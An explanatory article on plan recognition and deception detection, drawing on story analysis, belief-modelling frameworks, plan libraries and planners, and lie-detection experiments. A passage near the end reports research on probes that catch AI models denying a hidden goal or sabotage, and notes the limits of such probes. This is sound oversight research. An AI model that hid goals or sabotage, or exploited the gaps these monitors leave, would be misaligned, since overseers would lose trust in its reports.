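# Plan recognition in detecting deception: inferring a larger plan from a few observed actions

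## What plan recognition is and how a plan can deceive

Plan recognition is the task of inferring a person's or machine's larger plan from some of their actions. People do this constantly and with little effort. Someone who sees a colleague put on her coat and switch off her lamp infers that she is going home. Researchers in psychology and artificial intelligence have studied the task since the 1970s, at first mainly to explain how readers follow stories and listeners follow conversation. Plan recognition is also relevant to deception, because a deceiver can hide a harmful plan behind individually harmless steps.

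Suppose a new neighbour asks a householder which week the family will be on holiday. He admires the dog and asks whether it travels with them. He offers to take in their parcels, and a few days later he suggests keeping a spare key in case a pipe bursts. Good neighbours do all of this, but the same actions would also help a man who plans to burgle the house while the family is away.

In plan recognition, the neighbour is the *actor*, the householder is the *observer*, and each question or offer is a *step*. A *plan* is a set of steps, usually in a certain order, by which the actor means to reach a *goal*. Here the goal is either to do the family a favour or to steal the contents of their house. If the neighbour is a burglar, no single step reveals it, and the householder can discover it only by working out what the steps are for.

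A plan in this sense is what the actor intends to do, and it need not work. If the family has quietly cancelled its holiday, the burglar's plan will fail, but it is still his plan. An observer who considers only what would succeed will miss it, so she also has to consider what he believes.

### What goes in and what comes out

Several tasks have been called plan recognition. Mirsky, Keren and Geib (2026) distinguish three of them by their inputs and outputs in *Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition (PAIR) Tutorial*, written for the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence.

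| Task | What goes in | What comes out | Main difficulty | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity recognition | Noisy sensor readings over time | A label for each stretch of time | Noise in the readings | Dividing a football video into passes, clearances and throw-ins |
| Goal recognition | An ordered sequence of distinct symbols, such as named actions | A label, perhaps with a probability | Evidence for several conflicting hypotheses | Telling whether a computer user is searching the web, starting a document or confused |
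| Plan recognition | An ordered sequence of distinct symbols, such as named actions | A structure showing the plan, which can include tasks done, tasks still to do and the goal | Fitting small observations into larger patterns | Identifying what intruders in a computer network are after and how far they have got |

The householder has no trouble with activity recognition, since she can tell a question from an offer. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a survey of methods for one artificial agent to model another, also leave out activity recognition and assume that the observer can already identify the actions. Her difficulty begins with inferring the man's goal. A goal recogniser would give her the label "burglary", perhaps with a probability. A plan recogniser would also show that the man already has the dates and the key, that he still knows nothing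 about the alarm, and that he will probably bring it up. She can check that prediction and see how much time she has left.

A 1978 definition by the psychologist Charles Schmidt and two co-authors, quoted by Mirsky and colleagues, already required a recogniser to infer the actor's goal and to show which actions serve which subgoals. The tutorial advises against using the term "intent recognition" at all, because different groups mean different things by it. One meaning it lists, from philosophy, is a commitment to carrying out a plan. An actor can exploit the difference between a plan and that commitment to deceive an observer, who may correctly identify the plan that the actor's steps suggest even though the actor does not intend to complete it.

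### The actor's attitude to the observer

Recognition problems also differ in how the actor treats the observer. In *keyhole recognition*, the actor ignores the observer and acts as if nobody were watching. In *intended recognition*, he wants the observer to understand him and chooses his steps to make the plan clear, as speakers usually do in conversation. In *adversarial recognition*, he tries to mislead the observer or hide his plan from her.

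These are facts about the actor, and the observer may not know which of them holds. A burglar who studies the house from a parked car tries not to show any plan. The burglar at the fence wants the householder to recognise the neighbourly plan, and he helps her do so exactly as an honest man would. To her, his conduct looks like intended recognition. She may mistake an adversarial case for a cooperative one, since the form of his behaviour may give her no sign of the difference.

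An observer in this position has to reason about what the actor believes about her. Klock points out in a thesis on plan recognition that cooperative and adversarial cases both require reasoning about beliefs, but dealing with an opponent who may deceive also requires reasoning about nested beliefs, or beliefs about beliefs. Klock's program let artificial agents represent such beliefs and revise them without a user's help whenever the agents found an inconsistency.

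### The virtual plan

Research on reading produced an account of deception in these terms. In *Interacting plans*, Bruce and Newman (1978) examined what happens in stories and conversations when two people form and carry out plans while dealing with each other, and tried out their notation on a small part of "Hansel and Grethel". In *Analysis of Interacting Plans as a Guide to the Understanding of Story Structure*, Bruce (1979) applied the same approach to a shorter tale. Newman and Bruce (1984) returned to deception and social perception in a sequel, *Interpretation and manipulation in human plans*.

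Bruce starts from the fact that nobody has direct access to another person's plan. Each party to an interaction builds a model of the other from what the other does, and acts on that model. Bruce calls the model a *belief space*. Part of it holds what the person takes to be common ground, meaning the things he believes and thinks the other believes too. When two people do something familiar together, such as sharing a meal, the common ground includes a *social episode*, which consists of a pair of roles, the actions that go with each role, and the intentions that either person could reasonably infer from the other's actions, assuming they are cooperating. Usually one person starts the episode by proposing it, and it exists once both intend to keep it going. If neither person is deceiving the other, an analyst can describe the interaction from the common ground and ignore what each person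 privately thinks.

Nested beliefs make deception possible, because if P can think about what Q believes P is planning, P can try to change that belief. P can construct a plan for Q to believe in, which Bruce calls a *virtual plan*. It looks just like a real plan and differs only in that P wants Q to believe it but does not believe it himself. The plan P is actually carrying out is the *concealed plan*. The two generally overlap, since P does intend to take some of the steps in the virtual plan, and only the whole, or some critical part of it, is a pretence.

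A deceiver can rely on the observer to infer much of the false plan. A familiar opening can bring a whole episode to mind, including its sequence of actions and its assumptions about who wants what, without the deceiver asserting any of it. An invitation to breakfast would not fool someone who could not infer a breakfast from it. Bruce observes that the virtual plan therefore has to mimic ordinary social life as closely as possible, so most of what can be said about its form is also true of sincere dealings between people. This means a skilled deceiver may not do anything strange for an observer to notice.

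The habit is hard to give up because it is nearly always right. Newman (1986), in *The Role of Mutual Knowledge in the Development of Perspective Taking*, put children's growing understanding of a world shared with others at the centre of social development. People who treated every invitation as a possible trick would lose most of what that shared world offers them.

### The fox and the rooster

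Bruce's example is a story from a 1918 school reader. A dog and a rooster spend the night in a hollow tree in the woods, the rooster at the top and the dog inside the trunk. When the rooster crows in the morning, a fox hears him and decides to eat him for breakfast, but first has to get him down from the tree. The fox praises the rooster's singing and invites him to breakfast at his house. The rooster accepts, on the condition that his friend can come too. When the fox asks where the friend is, the rooster says that his friend is asleep in the hollow tree and that the fox must wake him. The fox, delighted at the prospect of two roosters, puts his head into the trunk, and the dog grabs him by the nose.

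On the surface, two animals are arranging a meal. The fox's part in the breakfast episode is to invite the guest, go home and eat. The guest's part is to accept, leave the tree, walk to the fox's house and eat. The fox only needs the guest to leave the tree, and he planned the rest of the breakfast to make that step look less dangerous than it is.

Bruce writes out the strategy behind the fox's words to show how they can advance both plans. A person who wants someone to do A first convinces him that they are friendly, then asks him to do either A or some larger thing, B, that includes A. In the virtual plan, A is eating breakfast together, and the fox asks for it directly. In the concealed plan, A is leaving the tree and B is the breakfast. The compliment and the invitation serve both plans. Bruce singles out one intention that cannot serve both, the intention to keep acting as host, because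 the fox will stop as soon as the rooster is within reach.

The rooster has seen through the scheme, but if he simply refused, the fox would think of another. So he pretends to be taken in, which Bruce calls *double deception*. He can't object to the concealed plan because he isn't supposed to know about it, so he proposes a change to the virtual one. He asks to bring a friend, as a real guest might, and the fox takes the request as a sign that his scheme is working. The rooster doesn't mention that the friend is a dog, and lets the greedy fox assume it is a second rooster. He truthfully says that he has a friend asleep in the hollow tree, but the fox is deceived because he fits these true statements into the wrong plan.

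Bruce uses strings of letters to keep track of who believes what. RB stands for what the rooster believes, FB for what the fox believes, RBFB for what the rooster believes that the fox believes, and so on. The plan to eat the rooster is in FB. The fox is confident that the rooster does not suspect it, so it is absent from FBRBFB. But the rooster does suspect it, so it is in RBFB. The rooster also believes that the fox has not noticed his suspicion, so the plan is absent from RBFBRBFB, four levels down. The rooster's scheme with the dog is in RB alone. If it had also been in FBRB, the fox would not have put his nose in the trunk. If the rooster had only wanted to stay alive, he could have stopped at RBFB and remained in his tree. He needs the deeper levels because he wants to use what he has found out without letting the fox know that he has found it out.

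A generous fox offering breakfast and a fox planning murder would take the same steps until the rooster reaches the ground. The first step that differs comes too late to help the rooster, so he can't rely on the steps to tell the two plans apart. According to Bruce, he relies instead on his knowledge that foxes like to eat roosters.

Readers of the story face the same problem with the rooster. Many of them, especially young children, take him for a fool who survives by luck. "Roosters are dumb animals!" one ten-year-old explained. On that reading, he meant to go to breakfast and bring his friend along, and he had no concealed plan. Both readings account for everything he says and does. According to Bruce, the choice between them appears to depend on a single *critical belief*, whether the reader thinks the rooster knows what foxes like to eat and uses that knowledge in his plan. When Bruce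 and his colleagues analysed what children said as they read the story, they found that experience with fables about foxes affected how the children interpreted it. He gives no figures, so the finding is best taken as an illustration of how people can agree on every observed step and still disagree about the plan, because they bring different knowledge to it.

Bruce acknowledges that the notation works well for two characters but badly for three. He also notes that if beliefs change during the story, the analyst needs a new set of diagrams for each point in time, and that the diagrams show a finished plan with only a sketch of how anyone arrived at it. The method is further limited for detecting deception because it relies on the narrator reporting the fox's thoughts before he speaks, which a real target of deception would not have. Bruce describes what an observer who has seen through a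 deception must have in mind, but he offers no procedure for inferring this from the steps alone.

### A field that assumed a friendly or indifferent actor

Plan recognition procedures came from computer science, where deception was seldom the concern. Albrecht and Stone trace an early use to dialogue systems, which had to work out what users wanted from what they typed or said, and whose users wanted them to succeed. The history by Mirsky and colleagues includes a 1986 program that used a stored set of known plans to identify which dish a cook was making, a 1992 program that interpreted stories, a 1997 physics tutor that followed a student's reasoning, and a 1998 software assistant that inferred what its user needed. The cook is indifferent to being observed, and the student and the software user benefit if the program interprets them correctly.

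In the neighbouring field of computer chess, researchers had long modelled the opponent, partly to exploit weaknesses in his play. Plan recognition research, however, usually assumed that the actor was cooperative or indifferent. Under that assumption, it is reasonable to accept whichever plan best fits the observed steps. A recogniser that works this way will infer from the fox's compliment and invitation that the plan is breakfast.

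## When detecting deception requires inferring a plan, and when it does not

To see through the neighbour or the fox, an observer has to consider what else his steps might be for. That takes effort and often ends in doubt, so it is worth knowing when she can detect a deception without it. The argument that she sometimes cannot runs as follows:

1. Each step may be true, if it is a statement, or permitted, if it is an act.
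2. The same steps fit an innocent plan.
3. What makes the steps deceptive is the actor's aim in taking them.
4. Therefore, to detect the deception, the observer must infer the aim.

She can't see an aim, so to judge whether there is one, she has to look for a plan that would connect the steps to it.

### Testing the argument

Not every deceiver limits himself to true statements and permitted actions. In *Reasoning About Deceit*, Bridewell and Isaac imagine a used-car salesman who says that a car's wheels are in great condition. He may be lying, in which case the wheels are bad. He may be *bullshitting*, with no idea what state they are in. Or he may be *paltering*, which means deceiving with true statements. In that case the wheels are fine, and he mentions them to keep the buyer from thinking about the car's other problems. Inspecting the wheels would expose the lie but not the paltering.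 The argument therefore applies to palterers, including the neighbour at the fence, but not to the many deceivers who say something false that the observer can check.

Steps that are each harmless may also be inconsistent with one another. In *Recognizing Deception* (2011), Bridewell and Isaac describe a patient who tells an emergency doctor that he has a terrible headache, that he is allergic to Tylenol, and that Vicodin really helped last time. Each remark is ordinary alone. But Vicodin combines a narcotic with acetaminophen, the active ingredient of Tylenol, so a man with this allergy should have reacted badly to it. The doctor has grounds for suspicion before she considers what the patient wants. The argument applies only when the steps fit the innocent plan about as well as the harmful one, as the fox's do until the rooster reaches the ground.

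Some deception involves no aim. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape and can't stop. An opossum plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to go out, just because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to believe. Smith and colleagues suggest finding out whether the dog is more like the opossum or the poker player by watching what it does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it has probably learned a habit. The argument concerns deceivers like the poker player, who act on what they expect someone else to think.

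Even where the premises hold, the conclusion does not quite follow, because the actor's aim may make his steps deceptive while something else reveals the deception. A banknote is counterfeit because of who printed it, but a shop assistant can detect a counterfeit by the feel of the paper without knowing who that was. In one version of the headache case, a nurse warns the doctor beforehand that the patient is a known addict who often comes in seeking narcotics. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the observer's only evidence is the steps and her general knowledge.

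### Deceivers and people who are merely wrong

An observer who knows that a statement is false still has to decide how to respond. She might confront a liar, but she would gently correct someone who was mistaken. Isaac and Bridewell (2014), in *Mindreading Deception in Dialog*, classify speakers with that choice in mind. In their example, two colleagues, Jones and Pratt, are talking at the office water cooler. Jones has heard that Smith will become a vice-president, and Pratt replies that Smith got the promotion by flattering the boss, Bartleby. Jones believes that Smith earned it.

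Pratt may sincerely believe what he says, perhaps because he misread some conversations between Smith and Bartleby. He may know that Smith earned the job and want to stir up a rivalry between Smith and Jones to improve his own chances of promotion. He may not know how Smith got the job and be trying to draw out the truth. Or he may neither know nor care, and only want to seem well informed. He may think that Jones is jealous and want to please him, which Isaac and Bridewell call *pandering*. Or he may be paltering, by truthfully mentioning that Smith flattered Bartleby so that Jones will wrongly conclude that flattery got Smith the job.

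Isaac and Bridewell sort these cases by the hearer's judgments of what the speaker believes about the statement and whether the speaker has an *ulterior motive*.

| What the hearer thinks the speaker believes | With an ulterior motive | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is false | Lying | Misspeaking |
| Nothing either way | Bullshitting | Ignorance |
| The statement is true | Paltering | False belief |

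Pandering can occur in any row, because a panderer says what he thinks the hearer wants to hear, whether or not he believes it.

An ulterior motive is a goal that the speaker ranks above the goals that a conversation normally implies. The main conversational goal, which comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, is to say only what you believe. A speaker with an ulterior motive is prepared to break this rule but may not need to. For example, a patient who wants Vicodin in order to sell it may really have the bad headache he reports. He is still being deceptive, because deception depends on the speaker's motive, and whether he believes his statement affects only the way he deceives.

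The table suits lying better than paltering. Pratt believes what he says, that Smith flattered Bartleby, but not the conclusion he wants Jones to draw. To catch him, Jones would have to infer that intended conclusion, which is already part of Pratt's plan.

Isaac and Bridewell also propose a way for a computer to represent these differences, the Framework for Identifying Deceptive Entities (FIDE). In FIDE, Jones has a model of Pratt with one compartment for beliefs and one for goals, and either can contain another model of someone's mind. The model of Pratt inherits Jones's beliefs unless something blocks them. If Jones thinks Pratt is mistaken, the beliefs compartment contains the belief that Smith did not earn the promotion, which blocks Jones's belief that Smith did. If Jones thinks Pratt is lying, the beliefs compartment inherits Jones's belief, and the goals compartment contains a model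 of Jones believing that Smith did not earn it. Pandering requires one more level, because Jones believes that Pratt believes that Jones wants Pratt to think Smith didn't deserve the promotion.

Jones does not need to fill in every compartment. If he knows that Pratt was away last month and has no inside knowledge, he only needs to decide whether Pratt is fishing or bullshitting. Isaac and Bridewell advise a hearer to infer no more about the speaker than the next action requires. If Pratt is Jones's equal, Jones can ignore the remark once he detects an ulterior motive, but if Pratt is his superior, Jones may need to know whether Pratt is hinting that he would like some flattery himself. FIDE can represent whichever conclusion Jones reaches, but it has no procedure for reaching one, and Isaac and Bridewell offer only a rough method.

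### How a motive separates a liar from someone mistaken

Bridewell and Isaac compare the headache patient who requests Vicodin with one who says that he is allergic to Advil but that Motrin helped last time. Both Advil and Motrin are ibuprofen, so he contradicts himself exactly as the Vicodin patient did. But neither drug has a recreational use, and the doctor can infer that he has confused the names or misremembered a reaction. With Vicodin, the patient could have either of two unrelated goals, pain relief or intoxication.

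In Bridewell and Isaac's model, a doctor begins by trusting her patient and adds each of his claims to her own beliefs. If the claims conflict and an ulterior motive could explain why, she removes them from her beliefs and records them as things he wants her to believe. She can then ask what he would gain if she believed them. Bridewell and Isaac require a conflict as well as a possible motive, since a doctor who suspected deception on the basis of motive alone would seem paranoid.

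The right response depends on whether the patient is mistaken or lying, and sometimes on why he is lying. The Advil patient needs someone to explain that the two drugs are the same. Isaac and Bridewell suggest that in an emergency department, the doctor only has to decide whether the Vicodin patient is lying, and turn him away if he is. A general practitioner may have to find out why he is lying, because she would send a dealer away but recommend treatment to an addict.

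The inference can easily go wrong. A man with a real headache can be as confused about Vicodin as about Motrin, and he does not necessarily want a drug because it could intoxicate him. Bridewell and Isaac worked through these cases on paper, so nobody knows how often their method would misclassify an honest patient as deceptive.

### Deception as a speaker's plan

FIDE builds on ViewGen, a dialogue program that Lee and Wilks used in the late 1990s to analyse deception as part of a speaker's plan. In ViewGen, the action of informing someone of something has two preconditions, that the speaker believes it and that he wants the hearer to believe it. When David says that Mark isn't here, the program normally attributes both the belief and the goal to him. But suppose it already has on record that Mark is here and that David knows it. The program then attributes only the goal, so it represents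 David as trying to convince it of something he does not believe. If the record instead showed that David thought Mark was out, the program would class him as mistaken.

Once the program has identified a deception, it can look for the plan behind it. It starts from David's beliefs, assumes he expects the deception to work, and searches for a plan that would lead to a goal someone in his position might well have. If David's plan has more steps than necessary, the program looks for an additional goal that would explain the extra steps, such as avoiding a certain topic.

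All this requires prior information about what David believes, which Lee and Wilks acknowledged the program would usually lack. If it has only its own belief that Mark is here, it cannot tell whether David is lying or mistaken. They classed recognising deception as keyhole recognition, because the speaker does not help the listener do it, and considered it difficult at best. They also thought their definition too strict for sophisticated deceivers, who may make an earlier statement to set up the deception or steer the conversation away from what they are hiding. They used the definition mainly to rule out deception, so that the program could recognise irony and other non-literal remarks.

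### Detecting deception without a plan

Often the observer doesn't need to infer a plan, because a fact contradicts what the actor says. In a review of lie detection methods, Brennen and Magnussen (2022) recommended looking for statements that conflict with the speaker's earlier statements or with other evidence. Hartwig et al. trained some of 82 police trainees to use evidence strategically, then had all of them question 82 mock suspects, some of whom were lying. Liars contradicted the evidence more when a trained interviewer questioned them. Trained interviewers correctly judged whether suspects were lying 85.4% of the time, compared with 56.1% for untrained interviewers. They needed the suspect's account and some evidence to compare it with, but they didn't need to know what the suspect hoped to achieve. The method doesn't help against an actor who says only true things, and as the Advil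 patient shows, a contradiction may be only a mistake.

An observer may also notice that events depart from their normal course. Bridewell and Isaac describe a mother who brings her daughter to a doctor for the fifth time in a year, reporting sinus trouble and stomach pain. The girl has seen three other doctors and had several tests and operations. The doctor finds nothing wrong, and the mother asks for more tests. She has *Münchausen by proxy*, a condition in which carers invent or cause illness in someone they look after. Their motives are often unclear, even to themselves, but Bridewell and Isaac argue that the doctor may be able to respond sensibly just by knowing that some ulterior motive exists. Looking for departures from the normal course works less well against an actor whose virtual plan closely imitates normal conduct, though an observer whom the actor can outwit may have little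 else to rely on.

A third possibility is to judge what someone says by a single good cue. People who use whatever cues they like are right about 54% of the time on average, little better than chance. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, cite an analysis of 88 behavioural cues in which liars and truth-tellers overlapped by 96% on the typical cue. They proposed ignoring almost all of these cues and judging a statement by how detailed it is. Someone who has lived through an event can usually describe it more fully than someone inventing it, and a liar may avoid details that could expose him.

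Verschuere and colleagues tested the idea in nine experiments. In the first, 39 students read handwritten accounts of people's recent activities on a university campus. Half the accounts were lies by people who had stolen an exam in a staged theft. Some students rated how truthful the accounts were, and their ratings hardly distinguished the true from the false. Others, who did not know that the study was about lying, rated only how verifiable the accounts were, and gave the true ones much higher scores. Two follow-ups with a total of 338 people confirmed this and found that ratings of detail worked about as well. When the researchers averaged each account's ratings and applied a cut-off, ratings of detail or verifiability classified 65–70% of accounts correctly, compared with 50–52% for ratings of truthfulness. These figures come from pooled judgements, so they do not show how well one person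 would do.

The sixth experiment came closer to a real interview. Four interviewers questioned 44 people in person, scored the detail in their statements from 0 to 10, and judged any statement that scored 6 or more to be truthful. They classified 91% of the truthful statements and 67% of the lies correctly, or 79% overall. In the last two experiments, people who used only detail were right 58.9% and 66.4% of the time, while those who also considered three other cues were right 54.3% and 59.1% of the time. A single cue helped only if it was a good one. In the seventh experiment, ratings of how much speakers averted their gaze barely separated liars from truth-tellers.

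Later work supports a more modest version of this result. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated the comparison with 549 people. Those who judged by detail with an explicit cut-off were right 67% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those who used several cues. Those who judged by detail without a cut-off had no advantage, at 62.4%. Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024), in *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic*, found in three studies that people who used the rule were more accurate than those who judged unguided, but were still partly misled by behaviour such as a liar holding the viewer's gaze.

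All the liars in the 2023 experiments were following instructions, and they described past events that a truthful person could have described in detail. The neighbour at the fence asks questions and makes offers instead of describing a past event, so the householder has no account whose detail she could judge.

An observer may be able to look inside an AI system. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input and estimates, for instance, whether the model is saying something it believes to be false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained on about 163,000 transcripts and tested on two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one model was lying, and a probe ranked its denial as more suspect in 99.5% of pairings. To catch sabotage, the researchers inserted a question after each action, such as whether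 the model had done anything the user had not asked for, and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". Denying a hidden act is a false statement, so the observer can look for the lie without inferring the plan. But the probes detect only statements the model itself believes to be false, and the researchers did not try to detect deceptive intent or misleading truths. Smith and colleagues (2025) questioned whether an intention must have any simple counterpart inside a model. A chess program may often attack by moving one piece out of another's way, although no part of the program represents that tactic and each such move emerges separately from its search. Deception might be spread through a model's computations in the same way. Smith and colleagues also argued that researchers need clear examples of strategic deception to show that a detector catches it, and that they must establish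 what the model believes and wants before they can label those examples.

### Where the requirement holds

An observer has to infer a plan when the actor's steps are true or permitted, they fit an innocent plan about as well as a harmful one, and she has no other way to expose him. In such cases, no fact contradicts him, his behaviour looks normal, he has given no account that she could judge by its detail, nobody has warned her, and she has no access to his thoughts. A deceiver then differs from an honest man only in the purpose of his steps. The neighbour is such a case as long as he is careful. If the householder discovered that he had given her a false name, she would know something was wrong without having to think about the parcels and keys.

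The householder would still not know what the deception was for. A doctor who suspects Münchausen by proxy can refuse to order more tests without understanding what the mother gets from them. But a man with a false name might be a burglar or might be hiding from his creditors, and the householder has reason to change her locks only if he is a burglar. She would have to infer his plan to choose a response, although she would now have good reason to look for one.

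## Listing the plans the steps could belong to

Before the householder can infer her neighbour's plan, she needs some plans to consider. He may want to be helpful, or he may want to burgle the house. These are *candidate plans*, plans that could explain the steps she has seen. If his real plan is not among her candidates, she will not find it however carefully she compares them. A computer program can produce candidates in two main ways. It can look the steps up in a *plan library*, a stored set of known plans, or it can use a model of what actions do to work out what someone could achieve by taking those steps.

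### A library of known plans

Henry Kautz and James Allen described an influential kind of library in 1986, and Kautz gave the full theory in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (1991). Their library is an *event hierarchy*, a network of event types with two kinds of link. An "is a" link connects a type of event to a more general type, such as making spaghetti to making noodles. A "has part" link connects a plan to its steps, such as making a pasta dish to making noodles, making sauce and boiling the noodles. An entry can also contain constraints, such as that the boiling comes after the noodle-making. The plans at the top of the hierarchy are not steps in anything larger.

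An observer cannot infer a plan from a step using the hierarchy alone. Hunting requires a gun, but someone who gets a gun may not be going hunting. Kautz therefore assumes that the library is complete, meaning that every step belongs to some top-level plan and the library contains every plan it could belong to. If only two plans in the library involve getting a gun, a man who gets one must be carrying out one of those two. An observer can also identify an event by elimination. If the only sauces in the library are Alfredo, pesto and marinara, a cook making a sauce that is neither Alfredo nor pesto must be making marinara.

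When there are several steps, the observer must also decide which of them belong together. Suppose a cook makes spaghetti and marinara sauce. The spaghetti could be for spaghetti marinara or spaghetti pesto, and the sauce could be for spaghetti marinara or chicken marinara, so she might be preparing two different dishes. Kautz's rule is to assume the fewest top-level plans that cover all the steps, and to accept whatever all the explanations with that few plans have in common. Spaghetti marinara covers both steps by itself, so the observer concludes that the cook is making it.

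### The man with a gun at the bank

Kautz introduces the rule with a library of four top-level plans.

| Plan | Steps |
|---|---|
| Hiking | Go to the woods |
| Hunting | Get a gun, go to the woods |
| Robbing a bank | Get a gun, go to a bank |
| Cashing a cheque | Go to a bank |

A man gets a gun, so he plans either to hunt or to rob a bank. Then he goes to a bank. Robbery explains both actions with one plan, while hunting and cashing a cheque would be two plans. An observer who prefers the explanation with the fewest plans therefore concludes that he plans to rob the bank.

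A man who cashes a cheque on his way to a hunting trip takes the same steps as a bank robber. Kautz mentions this man when he rejects the cruder principle that anyone who gets a gun and goes to a bank is a robber, but the fewest-plans rule leads to the same false accusation. Kautz answers that further knowledge can block the conclusion. If the observer knows that the man is not robbing the bank, she falls back on the two innocent plans. But she doesn't have this knowledge when she is trying to find out whether he is robbing the bank.

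Suppose the man next goes to the woods. No plan in the library covers all three steps, but three pairs of plans do: robbery and a hike, robbery and a hunt, or a hunt and a cheque. Because the last pair is innocent, the observer can no longer conclude that there was a robbery, although she has learned nothing new about what happened at the bank. The rule depends only on the number of plans in an explanation, not on how common each plan is. Hunters who need cash may well outnumber bank robbers, but that comparison is part of weighing the candidates.

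An observer who follows the rule can also clear a guilty man. Suppose the library's entry for burglary includes finding out when the family is away and getting a key, but not taking in parcels. Neighbourliness then explains everything the man at the fence has done, while burglary needs a second plan to explain the parcels. The observer will dismiss burglary because the burglar offered an unnecessary favour.

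### Generating plans from what actions do

A library contains only the plans that someone has thought to put in it. Kautz accepted this limit because he wanted to recognise stereotyped behaviour, and because a program that could build new plans by linking one action's effects to the next action's requirements would have infinitely many to consider. In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) avoided listing the plans. They looked for a suitable plan only when one was needed, using a *planner*, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a given goal.

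Their method requires a description of the starting situation, a list of possible goals and a model of each action, which states what must be true before someone can take it and what it changes. For each goal, the planner finds the cost of the cheapest plan, which is usually just the number of actions in it. It then finds the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches the same goal and also includes the observed steps in the right order. If *c*(*G*) is the first cost and *c*(*G* + *O*) the second, the program keeps goal *G* only when

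*c*(*G*) = *c*(*G* + *O*).

Ramírez and Geffner's method keeps a goal if one of the best routes to it includes all the observed steps. In one of their examples, someone starts in room A and may be heading for room C, I or K. The observer sees him go from A to B and later from F to G. At least one shortest route to I includes both moves, as does at least one to K, but no shortest route to C includes both, so the observer rules out C.

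How far this narrows the list depends on how much the observer sees. In one set of tests, an agent rearranged lettered blocks to spell one of about 20 possible words. When the program saw a tenth of the agent's steps, usually a single step, an average of 10.3 words remained on the list. With 30% of the steps visible, 3.7 remained, and with half visible, 2.1 did. Finding optimal plans took a long time, so Ramírez and Geffner also tried approximate methods. On the word problems, with a tenth of the steps visible, the fastest of these took less than a thousandth of the time, and its answers overlapped with the exact ones by 76%.

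A householder using this approach would not need an entry for burglary. If the model included the fact that a key opens a door, and the list of goals included having her silver, the planner could find a plan that began with an offer to look after the spare key. But the model would also have to include how actions change what people believe. Admiring her dog helps a burglar get the silver only if it makes her more trusting. If the model leaves out that effect, no optimal plan for burglary includes the compliment, so the strict test rules out burglary once the compliment is observed.

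Ramírez and Geffner considered only the plans that take the least effort, because a perfectly rational actor would carry out one of these. A deceiver who adds steps for show looks irrational to an observer whose model does not account for the show. Ramírez and Geffner suggested keeping every goal and treating it as less probable the more extra effort the observed steps add to reaching it. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* developed a probabilistic version, which assumes that each action has a definite effect and that both actor and observer know everything relevant about the starting situation. The assumption about knowledge fails if, for example, a burglar has not heard that the family cancelled its holiday.

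Ramírez and Geffner (2016), in *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing*, written in 2009, showed how to translate a standard plan library into a planning problem, so a planner can also recognize plans from a library. According to Pereira (2020), in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, library methods are fast and accurate, but building a library is laborious and takes a lot of knowledge about the field, while planning methods need much less. An observer with a library will miss an unfamiliar plan for a familiar goal. A planner can find that plan, but only if the goal is on its list and the model includes the effects the plan depends on.

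Most methods of either kind assume that their information is complete and correct. Pereira relaxed this assumption by letting a model include some requirements and effects of actions as possible instead of known. For example, someone who did not know whether a neighbour could copy her key could enter it as a possibility. His program then looked for *landmarks*, things that any plan for a goal must bring about, and checked how many of them the actor had achieved. At most levels of incompleteness, it recognised goals quickly and more accurately than earlier landmark methods that ignored the uncertain entries.

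### Why a few steps can have many explanations

People often pursue several plans at once, so an explanation of their steps may be a set of plans, and the number of possible explanations grows quickly as steps are added. In Kautz's library, the gun could be for hunting or robbery, and the visit to the bank could be to rob it or cash a cheque. If each step belongs to only one plan, these two steps have five explanations. They can be parts of one robbery, or they can belong to separate plans in four ways, one of which involves two different robberies. Adding the trip to the woods brings the total to twelve.

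Much of this growth comes from the number of ways to sort the steps into groups. Kautz put the worst case at the order of 2<sup>*n*</sup> groupings for *n* steps, or about a thousand for ten steps. If any steps can go together, ten steps can be grouped in 115,975 ways. He noted that earlier programs had all limited the number by assuming, in some form, that each new step continues the plan the actor was working on most recently. That assumption does not fit well when a man asks about the holiday in May, talks about football through June and offers to keep a key in July.

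A step may also serve two plans at once. A hunter who robs a bank on the way to the woods needs only one gun, and the fox's invitation was part of both the breakfast plan and the murder plan. A library program that allows for shared steps has more combinations to check, but one that doesn't may wrongly infer a second gun or miss one of the plans.

Other explanations remain open because the observer has not seen every step. Mirsky and Gal (2017), in *SLIM*, give the example of a cook who pours out flour and sugar. Many cakes start this way, and a program that works out a complete plan for each possible cake has to keep track of all those plans as the cook continues. Their program, SLIM, joins the observed steps into small fragments and connects these to a final goal only when necessary. It ran considerably faster than an earlier program that built complete plans, but its running time still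 grew exponentially in the worst case. Mirsky and Gal argue that a defender against a slow attack on a computer network can often respond to a fragment, such as identity theft, before knowing the purpose of the whole attack. The householder could likewise refuse to hand over a key before working out why the neighbour wanted it.

Steps may also be missing because the actor has given up. A man who planned a robbery but lost his nerve may already have bought a gun and visited a bank. In *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment*, Geib and Goldman (2003) called recognizing abandoned plans an open problem and proposed that the observer revise her probabilistic model of what the actor is doing. The problem matters for deception because a virtual plan also stops partway. When the fox stops acting as host, someone who knows only about the breakfast might think he has changed his mind.

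Researchers have reached different results about how hard the search for explanations is in general, depending on their assumptions. Geib's *Assessing the Complexity of Plan Recognition* measures difficulty by the number of explanations a program must consider to avoid missing any, and identifies features of plan libraries that make this number large. Vilain compared plan recognition to parsing a sentence. He showed that recognition in Kautz's scheme is *NP-complete*, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, when plans have both general and specific versions and their steps can come in more than one order. He also identified easier versions of the problem.

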